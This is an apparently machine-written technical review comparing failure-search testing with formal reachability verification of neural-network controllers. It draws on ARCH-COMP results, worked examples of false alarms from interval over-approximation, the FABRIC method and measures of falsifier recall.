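*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve recorded episodes, such as those from training, into new episodes that are likely to fail. On two benchmark tasks, it found significantly more faults than random testing. The search doesn't have to run the policy, but *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone then has to check each failing episode against the real policy. A verifier's abstract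 counterexample needs a similar replay.

More elaborate guidance doesn't always improve testing. MDPFuzz mutates test inputs and favours those that expose a weakness or lead to unfamiliar states. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) confirmed that it finds faults, but also found that a simpler version without the preference for unfamiliar states did better.

Some failures also could not have been avoided by any policy. *Debugging a Policy* (2022) proposes counting a failure as a bug only if another policy would have done better in the same situation. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, apply this to safety in planning problems where an action can have several outcomes. They search for runs that end in failure, then check whether any policy could still have avoided failure from the states along each run. The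 policy is at fault where it moves from a state where failure was avoidable to one where it was not.

Deciding whether a state is safe requires a proof, so this kind of testing already includes some verification. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) presents a faster algorithm for this decision. It tries to prove that the existing policy is safe from the given state, and changes the policy as little as possible whenever it finds an unsafe state. This works well because a safe policy often differs only slightly from the original.

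Members of the same research group also verify neural policies over many steps. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann group states by which statements in a list are true of them, then compute which groups the policy can reach. A finer list may remove a false alarm.

No study appears to run both a guided failure search and multi-step verification on the same neural policy for CartPole or MountainCar, with the same start states and horizon. VESPA comes closest, but it used decision trees and plain random sampling.

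## What happens when both kinds of tool run on shared benchmark controllers?

The yearly ARCH competition (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) has one category for reachability tools, which try to verify systems with neural-network controllers, and another for falsification tools, which search simulated systems for failures. No controller appears in both categories, so the contest compares tools only within each category. The results still show how each kind of tool reaches its verdicts and how far to trust them.

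### Rules and checks

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest verification category, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of equations for the plant, a neural network, a box of start states and a requirement, usually to stay inside one region or to reach another within a fixed time. The teams package their tools so that they can all run on the same server, which has a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory. The teams may tune their settings for each benchmark. The code is public and anyone can rerun it, but the organisers describe no independent check of the proofs.

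*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight tools in the falsification category. These tools look for input signals that break requirements written in temporal logic. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Teams run the tools on their own machines and submit the failing inputs. A separate program then checks that each input stays within the permitted range and breaks the requirement.

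This check is simpler than checking a proof, but it has also had problems. It rejected some inputs for an engine model because a throttle angle just below the limit of 61.2 degrees had been rounded up to 61.2 in the submitted file. In the previous year's contest, described in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the check also rejected several failures of a neural controller that the organisers then confirmed by hand. The checking program's developer had left the contest, and nobody had time to find the bug.

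### What the reachability tools could verify

Several benchmarks have more than one controller or scenario, which makes 23 problems in all. The table gives the 2026 verdicts, with running times in seconds. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 | verified, 0.1 |
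| TORA (cart on a spring), ReLU network | 4 | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 65.6 | – |
| TORA, tanh network | 4 | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.04 |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 4 | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.04 |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | verified, 4.1 | violated, 0.03 |
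| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67.3 | verified, 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | 4 | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Airplane | 12 | violated | violated | violated | – |
| VerticalCAS, 8 problems | 3, plus last advisory | 3 verified, 5 violated | 3 verified, 5 violated | 2 verified, 2 violated | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
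| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33.4 | verified, 3,465.8 | unknown, 9.5 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown, 95.0 | – | unknown, 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | verified, 411.6 | verified, 134.9 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22.5 | verified, 7.6 | verified, 32.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | verified for a smaller start box, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

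At least one tool verified 14 of the 23 problems for the full start box, and seven others have violations. Docking and the full CartPole problem are still open. An "unknown" verdict usually means the computed set was too large to prove anything.

The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a problem is to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds but could not settle the four-variable docking problem. CartPole is hard partly because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in the 10-second run. The requirement is also strict, since the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on. CORA's proof covers a box of starting states 40 per cent as wide as the original in each of the four dimensions, or about 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

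How a controller is trained can matter more than the choice of tool. The two navigation networks are the same size and perform the same task, but one was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach agreed wherever all three reached a definite verdict. The fourth tool, immrax, analysed a slightly different system, in which the network reacts continuously. In the benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. This difference reverses the verdict for the single pendulum, because with continuous feedback a run from one corner of the start box doesn't reach the required region in time. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but describe it as verified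 in their text.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware, with a fifth tool, NNV. The verdicts of the four returning tools hardly changed in 2026, though JuliaReach became faster, finishing its proof for the double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40. The networks remain small, with fewer than a thousand neurons each.

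### Simulation settled the violations

The reachability tools found the violations by simulation. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, and CROWN-Reach includes a sampling-based falsifier. JuliaReach started its simulation from the highest value of every variable. Ordinary simulation solves the equations only approximately, so in the airplane and double-pendulum cases CORA and JuliaReach then computed a reachable set around the failing run, which confirmed that the failure wasn't a numerical error.

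| Violated problem | CORA (s) | CROWN-Reach (s) | JuliaReach (s) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 | One run, enclosed in a reachable set by CORA and JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | The same |
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration, descent at 25.5 ft/s | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | Single runs |
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration, 28.5 ft/s | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | Single runs |
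| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, 22.5 ft/s | 0.06 | 0.20 | – | Single runs |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, 25.5 ft/s | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | Single runs |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, 28.5 ft/s | 0.03 | 0.04 | – | Single runs |

These failures were easy to find. The airplane's roll, pitch and yaw can each start at 1 radian, which is already the limit. The double pendulum's angles and angular velocities can start as high as 1.3, and their limit is 1.5.

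Most of the VerticalCAS violations provide little evidence about the networks, because no network could have met the requirement in four of the five violated problems. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten one-second checks. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the ownship is descending at 28.5 feet per second and immediately pulls up this hard, it is only 93 to 97 feet above the intruder after two seconds. At 25.5 feet per second, an ownship that starts 129 feet above is 99.5 feet above after two seconds. A stronger advisory could have kept the aircraft far enough apart only in the fifth problem, where the ownship starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second.

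The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and still have 15 seconds left when the checks end, so a violation here isn't a near mid-air collision either.

### The neural controllers in the falsification category

Two of the falsification models have neural controllers. One holds a magnet in the air at a position that the user sets. If the magnet is too far from the set position, it must return within two seconds and then stay close for another second. "Close" means within 0.005 + β × the set position, where β is normally 0.03. The contest also includes a version with β = 0.04, which is easier to meet.

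The tools vary the set position over 40 seconds. Each team chooses the shape of the signal in the "free" version, while the "fixed" version requires exactly three constant segments. The table shows how many of each method's ten trials found a failure, with the mean number of simulations in the successful trials in brackets. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the model and replays what it finds on the original. ATheNA combines robustness with a hand-written score, and ForeSee uses tree search over the parts of the requirement. ConBO-LS, part of the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, uses a statistical model to choose its next test. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to generate new inputs.

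| Method | Free, β = 0.03 | Fixed, β = 0.03 | Free, β = 0.04 | Fixed, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 (39) | 10 (277) | – | – |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 10 (129) | 0 | 4 (358) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | 10 (53) | 0 | 1 (305) |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 10 (127) | 9 (326) | 5 (809) |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158) | – | 10 (170) |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (367) | 10 (76) | 0 | 0 |

With free signals, random sampling needed fewer simulations than the guided tools ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS, though this comparison is rough because the teams used different signal shapes. With the fixed format, where all the tools searched the same inputs, random sampling was the slowest. A small change in the requirement made a large difference. With β = 0.04, only GLLMPro found a failure in every fixed-format trial.

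The means can also mislead because they leave out unsuccessful trials. ARIsTEO's mean of 25 simulations, the best in the first column, excludes seven trials in which it found no failure. If those trials used their full allowance, ARIsTEO ran about 3,500 simulations for each failure it found.

The second neural model is a steam condenser whose controller is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The steam flow can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th second to the 35th. In 2026, five tools tried the free version of this problem ten times each, with a combined limit of 75,000 simulations, and none found a violation.

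But in 2025, a tool called FReaK had made the steam controller break the same requirement in all ten trials, with an average of 45 simulations. FReaK didn't take part in 2026, so anyone who looked only at that year's results could have concluded that the controller was safe. FReaK fits a simpler model to the simulations it has already run and computes that model's reachable set. It then picks the trajectory in the set that breaks the requirement by the most, or comes closest to breaking it, and runs the same input on the real simulator. On the magnet controller with free signals, it needed an average of two simulations for β = 0.03 and 31 for β = 0.04.

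Part-X, another method in Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to give a statistical guarantee by estimating what share of the possible inputs leads to failure. For the free version of the steam condenser, its 95 per cent upper bound was zero to the precision given. It also gave an upper bound of zero for a car-following model in which it had found failures in nine of ten trials. These bounds may miss very small failure regions, so a bound of zero does not prove safety.

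### Why the two categories share no controller

VerticalCAS and the other verification benchmarks come with explicit equations and feedforward networks, which have no memory. Their uncertainty is mostly in the start state. The falsification models are Simulink programs built from connected blocks. To verify one, someone would have to turn the blocks into equations, including any delays, switches or lookup tables. The steam condenser's recurrent network also has internal memory, which a verifier would have to track as part of the state.

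Input signals are another obstacle, because if a signal can change freely for 40 seconds, the set a verifier computes can quickly become too large to be useful. Some requirements are also harder to check than others. Checking whether a set stays inside a box is simple, but the magnet's requirement depends on when the magnet left the permitted range and how long it stays within that range after returning.

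A shared benchmark is still possible. In the fixed version of the magnet problem, three numbers define the whole input signal, and a verifier could treat them as extra start variables. Running a falsifier on the verification benchmarks would be even easier, because they already come as MATLAB functions with separate network files. The falsifier could simulate them and search over the start box.

### Reinforcement-learning controllers in Simulink

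In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) built a larger set of learned controllers for testing. They trained reinforcement-learning controllers to replace the conventional ones in nine Simulink systems, including a wind turbine, a rocket landing and a chemical reactor. The models have 56 to 919 blocks.

The comparison began with 100 random simulations of each controller. The learned controllers met the main safety requirement more reliably than the conventional ones for the steam condenser and the water tank, but less reliably for the wind turbine and automatic parking. For every system, at least one controller had no safety failures in these runs. This is weak evidence of safety, because after 100 runs without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

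Song and colleagues then used the falsification tools Breach and S-TaLiRo on the systems that had passed. They concluded that existing falsifiers, mostly designed for conventional controllers, were not effective enough on learned ones. However, the learned controllers may have had fewer failures to find, and they didn't use a verifier to check this.

The nine learned systems have not become a common test for both approaches, since neither 2026 ARCH category uses the full set, although both contain related plants. Adaptive cruise control comes closest to a shared problem. In the verification benchmark, the car in front follows a fixed braking command for five seconds. Song and colleagues used a different learned controller, let the front car's acceleration vary, and checked the distance for 50 seconds. A proof for the verification benchmark therefore can't settle their version of the problem.

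Lyu later proposed five artificial models for the ARCH falsification category, which added them in 2025 because it had too few benchmarks. A program generates each model by training it on signals that satisfy a chosen requirement. The models test search tools on learned behaviour, but they don't control a plant.

### What the contests can show about search and proof

The steam condenser is the clearest example of why it is risky to rely on unsuccessful searches, even by five different tools. But the contests don't show that verifiers are better at finding failures, because simple simulations found all seven violations in the verification category. None of these problems is known to contain failures as rare as those König and colleagues found in a CartPole policy.

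Running times can't be compared across the categories either. The verification category measures seconds on one server, while the falsification category counts simulations on many machines. The simulation count leaves out the time a tool spends choosing its next input, which may be long for FReaK's optimisation or GLLMPro's calls to a language model. It can also leave out preparation. The ATheNA team reverse-engineered each model to write its scores, and the team behind another tool, FlexiFal, chose the size of its initial dataset by trial and error.

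A more useful comparison would run the falsifiers on the 23 verification problems. Any failure they found on the 14 verified problems would point to a bug or a difference between the models. Spacecraft docking would be the best test, because nobody knows whether the controller always keeps the spacecraft within its speed limit, which falls as it approaches its target. At the nearest corner of the start box, the spacecraft can begin at 0.396 metres per second with a limit of 0.403. JuliaReach verified the controller only when it halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much wider margin. A guided search could concentrate on that corner, where a small control error would be enough to break the limit.

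## How often is a verifier's alarm false, and why?

A sound verifier's alarm is false if no real trajectory starting in the region it could not prove safe fails. In the 2026 ARCH competition, the reachability tools returned six "unknown" verdicts, and in three of those cases another tool proved the same controller safe. False alarms come from slack, the gap between the set of states a verifier computes and the set the loop can reach.

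### A false alarm worked out by hand

Take the toy loop from the first section without its disturbance. The state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller's command is −0.5x, and the next state is the sum of the two:

x′ = x − 0.5x

Each step halves the state, so after one step it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose a verifier works with intervals and ignores that the state and the command depend on the same x. It adds the state's range, [−1, 1], to the command's range, [−0.5, 0.5], and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. To reach 1.5, x would have to be 1 in the state term and −1 in the command term. If everything beyond 1.4 is unsafe, the verifier raises a false alarm.

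Splitting the start set at zero removes the false alarm. For x between 0 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0, so the sum lies in [−0.5, 1]. The other half gives [−1, 0.5], and together they give [−1, 1]. With N equal pieces, the largest computed distance from zero is 0.5 + 1/N, so four pieces give 0.75 and twenty give 0.55. But a system with four state variables, such as CartPole, needs 160,000 boxes at twenty pieces per dimension.

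The error compounds because each step starts from the previous step's inflated interval.

| Furthest distance from zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Computed without splitting | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 | 5.06 |
| Computed, split at zero once, at the start | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.56 |
| Computed, split at zero before every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

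Without splitting, the computed interval is three times too wide after one step and 81 times too wide after four. A single split at the start only delays the false alarm until the third step. Splitting before every step prevents the false alarm, but the verifier still can't show that the state shrinks.

### Where the slack comes from

The mistake in the example is that the verifier ignores how the action depends on the state. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that this happens whenever a verifier uses only the network's range of outputs. The calculation then treats the controller as an adversary that can choose the worst command in that range at any state.

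A verifier can avoid this by keeping a formula that links the command to the state. If the command is always within 0.1 of −0.5x, the next state must be within 0.1 of 0.5x, which gives [−0.6, 0.6] without any splitting. Jafarpour and colleagues used straight-line bounds of this kind and applied their method to a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables. More detailed formulas can follow the network more closely, but they usually need much more computation.

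A second source of slack is the wrapping effect, which arises when a verifier encloses a rotated set in an upright box. When a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the square's area. If every step rotates the set by 45 degrees and the verifier draws a new box each time, the box has 256 times the original area after one full turn, though the true set is back where it began. The problem grows with dimension, and in four dimensions a single rotation can require a box with 16 times the volume.

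Lin and colleagues measured how much this slack builds up in a simplified version of their rover problem, with one obstacle and a small neural controller. They used both their Hamilton-Jacobi method and NNV, which redrew a box at every step, to compute the states from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given time. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi set for a horizon of half a second and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

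Some verifiers use Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an error interval and so track how the variables depend on each other. The error interval still grows, so shrink wrapping periodically absorbs it into a new, slightly larger polynomial set. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) notes that this reduces error in the long run but works badly in high dimensions when the new set is a box. For controllers that run an optimisation at each step, which adds many variables to the analysis, the paper proposes wrapping the physical variables and the controller's own variables separately.

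Bounds on the network add slack even when the verifier tracks the state well. A ReLU unit's response, for example, bends at zero. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a fast verifier may replace the bent curve with the area below a straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). At an input of zero, this area includes an output of 0.5, although the real output is zero. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. An exact verifier treats the two sides of the bend as separate cases, but n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

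Nonlinear dynamics cause a similar problem. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, then (a + b)² lies between 0 and 4. Expanding it to a² + 2ab + b² and bounding each term separately gives an interval from −2 to 4, which includes negative values that a square cannot take. Jafarpour and colleagues use this function to show that rewriting an equation can change its bounds. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) instead bounds each nonlinear function between upper and lower surfaces made of flat pieces, which an optimiser can handle together with the network.

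Finally, a small overestimate of the possible states can become a large one at a decision boundary. Suppose a policy subtracts 0.5 from x when x is zero or more and adds 0.5 when x is negative. If the true set is [0, 0.2], every state in it ends between −0.5 and −0.3. But if rounding has widened the computed set to [−0.001, 0.2], the negative states in it move to about 0.5, and the verifier must track them as a second set for the rest of the run.

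This effect causes the slack that König and colleagues found in CartPole. It also led them to choose boxes over zonotopes there, because the policies switch actions often and a verifier can cut a box without rounding.

### Analysing two control steps together

Cai and colleagues tried to reduce two of these errors in the TaxiNet proof by Katz and colleagues. That proof used only the range of steering angles in each grid cell, so it lost the dependence between the aircraft's state and its steering. It also rounded the result of each control step out to whole grid cells, which added error at every step because the next step started from those cells.

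Their first change, composition, joins the network and the aircraft's equations into one calculation from the current state to the next. They initially gave the whole calculation to the verifier α,β-CROWN, but it failed on the steering equation because its rough first estimate of the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded. They then used nnenum, an exact network verifier that keeps each output linked to the inputs that produced it. For the aircraft's motion, they used straight-line approximations with a bound on the error.

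Their second change, unrolling, places two copies of the loop in a row and snaps the result to the grid only after the second copy. The program also computes the sets after one step, so it doesn't skip the states in between.

From a single starting cell, the original method marked 55 cells as reachable after two control steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and unrolling reduced it to 25. Over the full start set, the number of cells marked reachable fell from 661 to 240. Most of this drop came from composition, which alone reduced the number to 383. At least 64 per cent of the cells in the original final set were therefore unreachable.

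The original method could already prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from most start states, so these gains did not change the main verdict. Cai and colleagues then made the problem harder in two ways to find cases where the gains would change it.

| Change | Start states | Original method | Composition | Composition and two-step unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells twice as wide and twice as high | Up to 9 m from the centre line and 10 degrees off course | Fails at 3 seconds | Fails at 3 seconds | Proves safety |
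| Controller with less training | 0 to 9.9 m on one side, heading error from −10 to 0 degrees | Fails at 15 seconds | Proves safety | Proves safety |

The alarms in both cases were false, because a sound method proved the same start states safe. But the first case is partly artificial, since the verifier's coarse grid created the difficulty.

The extra precision took 77 times as much computing, on a taxiing problem with only two state variables. Composition alone took about 51 hours of machine time for all the grid cells, while two-step unrolling took 3,955 hours, or 165 days, spread over several machines.

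Unrolling took much less computation in Cai and colleagues' second case study, a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The networks were too large for exact analysis, so they used α,β-CROWN, which could handle the car's simpler equations. For the convolutional controller at 10 control steps per second, one-step analysis took 125 hours and three-step analysis took 374 hours.

The braking problem also shows how much error snapping to a grid can add. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. But if it can cross into the next cell at all, the one-step method assumes it could be anywhere in that cell. In the computation, the car can therefore advance a whole cell every step, or 12 metres per second. It can eventually hit the obstacle even from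 60 metres away, so the method could not prove any cell safe.

Cai and colleagues found that a controller was easier to verify when it ran at 5 steps per second instead of 20. The share of cells that neither simulation nor three-step analysis could settle fell from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent, because the program snapped the set to the grid less often. It fell even though the controller had become slightly worse, with 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells found in simulation.

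### Working from both ends

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, from March 2026, shortens the chain of errors by dividing the horizon between forward and backward analysis. The hand-worked example shows why this can help. Suppose everything beyond 3 is unsafe. Forward analysis without splitting gives a bound of 3.375 at the third step, which raises a false alarm. Backward analysis shows that a state can pass 3 at the third step only if it is already beyond 6 at the second. The forward bound at the second step is 2.25, so the loop is safe. Even a very loose backward bound of 2.3, instead of 6, would have been enough to show this.

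To prove that a system avoids the unsafe states, FABRIC follows three steps:

1. Run forward analysis from the start states for the first part of the horizon, and check that no computed set touches the unsafe states.
2. Run backward analysis from the unsafe states for the remaining steps, to find every state that may lead to them.
3. Check that the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets.

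Backward analysis has to start with loose bounds, because the earlier states could lie anywhere in the operating domain and the bounds must hold over all of it. FABRIC uses these bounds to compute a box around the possible earlier states, then repeats the calculation with that box as the domain. It stops when the box hardly shrinks any more, or after ten rounds.

To prove that a system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs a set of states that are all certain to reach it. It samples points in the backward box, keeps those for which forward analysis stays inside the goal, and fits a large box among them. It then certifies the whole box with a final forward analysis, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the samples.

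The paper compares FABRIC with the forward method from *Polyhedral Enclosures* on three systems from the ARCH competition: TORA, Unicycle and Attitude. For each system, it trains three new networks, one with half as many neurons as the competition's controller, one with the same number and one with twice as many. The table gives the times in seconds for the middle size.

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid unsafe states | FABRIC, both |
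|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

The paper reports speedups of up to about seven times on Unicycle, but these compare FABRIC's time on one property with the time of a forward run that settles both. For both properties together, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on Unicycle, but took about twice as long on Attitude and roughly eight times as long on TORA.

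These are gains in time, and the paper does not count how many false alarms the combined method removes. Its separate tests of backward analysis give more information about slack. After five backward steps, repeated refinement of the domain reduced the computed volume to about a quarter for TORA and Unicycle, and from 25,700 to 125 for Attitude. Both Attitude sets contain every state that can reach the target, so at least 99.5 per cent of the unrefined set, by volume, was slack, meaning states that cannot reach it. Because Attitude has six dimensions, this roughly 200-fold reduction corresponds to shrinking each side of the box by a factor of only about 2.4.

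### Measuring the false-alarm rate

Sampling can put an upper limit on the share of alarms that are false:

1. Run the verifier and list the regions it leaves unproved.
2. Simulate many runs from each of these regions, with the same controller, dynamics and permitted disturbances.
3. Count the regions with at least one failing run. Their alarms are real.
4. Divide the number of remaining regions by the number of unproved regions.

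The result is only an upper limit because sampling can miss failures in the remaining regions. After 1,024 clean runs from random starts in a region, up to 0.29 per cent of its starts could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence, and one failing start is enough to make the alarm real. The limit is even weaker when an adversary may choose the disturbances, as in the rover study by Lin and colleagues.

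A more precise verifier gives a lower limit on how many of a less precise verifier's alarms are false. If both analysed the same system, every region that the less precise one flagged and the more precise one proved safe was a false alarm.

Cai and colleagues didn't publish a false-alarm rate for the braking system, but their counts give a lower and an upper limit. They divided the states into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from each. An alarm was real if any simulation from its cell failed. An alarm from a shorter analysis was false if three-step analysis proved the cell safe. The table covers the convolutional controller. It follows the paper's main text because an appendix table swaps the labels for 5 and 20 steps per second.

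| Control steps per second | Steps analysed together | Unproved cells | Real alarms found by simulation | False alarms shown by three-step proof | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10,000 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 27–65% |
| 20 | 2 | 9,616 | 3,463 | 2,285 | 24–64% |
| 20 | 3 | 7,331 | 3,463 | – | 0–53% |
| 10 | 1 | 9,610 | 3,521 | 5,349 | 56–63% |
| 10 | 2 | 7,108 | 3,521 | 2,847 | 40–50% |
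| 10 | 3 | 4,261 | 3,521 | – | 0–17% |
| 5 | 1 | 7,141 | 3,617 | 3,176 | 44–49% |
| 5 | 2 | 4,117 | 3,617 | 152 | 4–12% |
| 5 | 3 | 3,965 | 3,617 | – | 0–9% |

At 5 steps per second, nearly half of the one-step method's alarms were false, compared with at most 9 per cent of the three-step method's. The "real" failures are real only in the system the verifier analysed, which is the model with generated images.

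The false-alarm rate also depends on the size of the regions. Suppose 1 per cent of a start interval fails. A verifier that treats the whole interval as one region raises one alarm, which is real. If the verifier divides the interval into 100 equal slices and cannot prove five of them safe, but only one of those five contains a failure, 80 per cent of its alarms are false. The second analysis is still far more useful, because it proves 95 per cent of the interval safe.

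A false-alarm rate should come with the share of safe regions that the verifier failed to prove safe. In the MountainCar test by König and colleagues, at most 39 of the 3,446 slices without a simulated failure (1.1 per cent) lacked a proof.

### How few rates there are

Very few studies of closed-loop verification appear to report how many alarms were false. König and colleagues used the same verifier on two tasks and found that at most 1.4 per cent of alarms were false on MountainCar, but 16 of 21 were false on CartPole.

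One can calculate another false-alarm rate from the comparison by Lin and colleagues. Barring numerical error in their solver, their own set contains every unsafe state, so if the region that NNV could not prove safe is larger, the excess volume is a false alarm. That excess was at least 46 per cent of NNV's region for a horizon of half a second, and at least 68 per cent for 2.5 seconds.

Some other studies report coverage, which doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Clavière and colleagues proved about 90 per cent of their ACAS Xu start states safe in roughly 12 days of computing. The remaining tenth may contain real failures, false alarms or both, as may the inconclusive cells in the original TaxiNet proof.

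Bak and Tran replayed some of the verifier's alarms and found a collision, so the original ACAS Xu networks are unsafe. To learn what share of the alarms were false, they would have had to replay the alarms from every unproved region, even after finding that collision.

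## How much of a known unsafe set does a failure search find?

A verifier can raise false alarms, and a failure search can miss real failures. Falsifier recall measures how much of a known unsafe set the search finds. There are three ways to calculate it:

- by volume: the share of the unsafe start states that the search finds;
- by probability: the share of the total failure probability that belongs to the failures it finds;
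- by failure type: the share of the distinct kinds of failure of which it finds at least one example.

In the toy loop, every start state more than 0.4 from the centre line can fail within four steps. But failures are much more common from starts further out, where weaker pushes are enough. With uniform random draws, the outer half of the unsafe start states, beyond 0.7, accounts for 31 in every 32 failing runs. A search that found all of those failures and no others would have a recall of 97 per cent by probability but only 50 per cent by volume.

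Recall by type can be different again. Suppose a controller has a common failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per run and a rare one with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly the rates at which ACAS Xu collided in same-altitude and different-altitude encounters. In 1.5 million uniform random runs, a tester would expect 15 common failures and 0.075 rare ones. The chances of seeing each at least once are:

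- common failure: 1 − e⁻¹⁵, or almost 100 per cent;
- rare failure: 1 − e^(−0.075), or about 7 per cent.

The common failure makes up 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁸) = 99.5 per cent of the failure probability, so the test almost always covers at least that much. But on average it finds only about 54 per cent of the failure types.

If the designers fix the common failure and repeat the test, they have a 93 per cent chance of a clean result even though the rare failure is still there. An engineer who put the probability of such a failure at 50 per cent before the test should still put it at 48 per cent after a clean result. It takes about 60 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the rare failure.

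The 99.5 per cent figure also depends on counting a whole type of failure as found after one example. A list of failing runs is a set of points with no volume, so to measure recall by volume or probability, a tester needs a rule for how much of the surrounding region each point counts for. The tester might count the grid cell that contains the point, or every failure within some distance of it.

### Where known unsafe sets come from

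Calculating recall requires knowing the unsafe set. If the states, actions and disturbances all take a finite number of values, a program can compute this set exactly. It marks the states that are already unsafe, then, for each step of the horizon, marks every state from which some disturbance leads to a marked one. With 100 values per variable, four state variables give 100 million states and six give a trillion.

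State quantization limits the network to finitely many inputs, but the aircraft's position can still vary continuously. Bak and Tran's backward analysis accounts for this. It would have produced a nearly exact unsafe set for the rounded ACAS Xu networks if they had run it to the end, but they stopped at the first collision confirmed by replay.

Grids can also give a near-exact closed-loop unsafe set for systems with two or three state variables. Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the taxiing controller this way, although interpolation can make the map label safe states unsafe or unsafe states safe. Cai and colleagues' braking study bounds the unsafe set more reliably, because simulation confirmed some cells as unsafe and a verifier proved others safe.

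Other methods count a network's unsafe inputs, but most consider only a single decision. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari and others extended the usual question of whether any input violates a property to how many inputs do. A program can find the exact count by repeatedly splitting the input region until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but it has to solve a verification problem for every piece, and each one can take exponential time. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) notes that this soon becomes infeasible and offers an approximate method for finding safe regions, which also works for unsafe ones.

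The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists five methods that can enumerate regions in this way. Four of them, including the only exact one, cover one decision at a time. The fifth covers several steps but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

A complete list of bad decisions can't be used to score a closed-loop search, because a bad decision doesn't always lead to a failure. In principle, one could join several copies of the network and the system's equations into one large network, as Cai and colleagues did for two steps, and count its unsafe inputs. The computation required would rise steeply with each added step.

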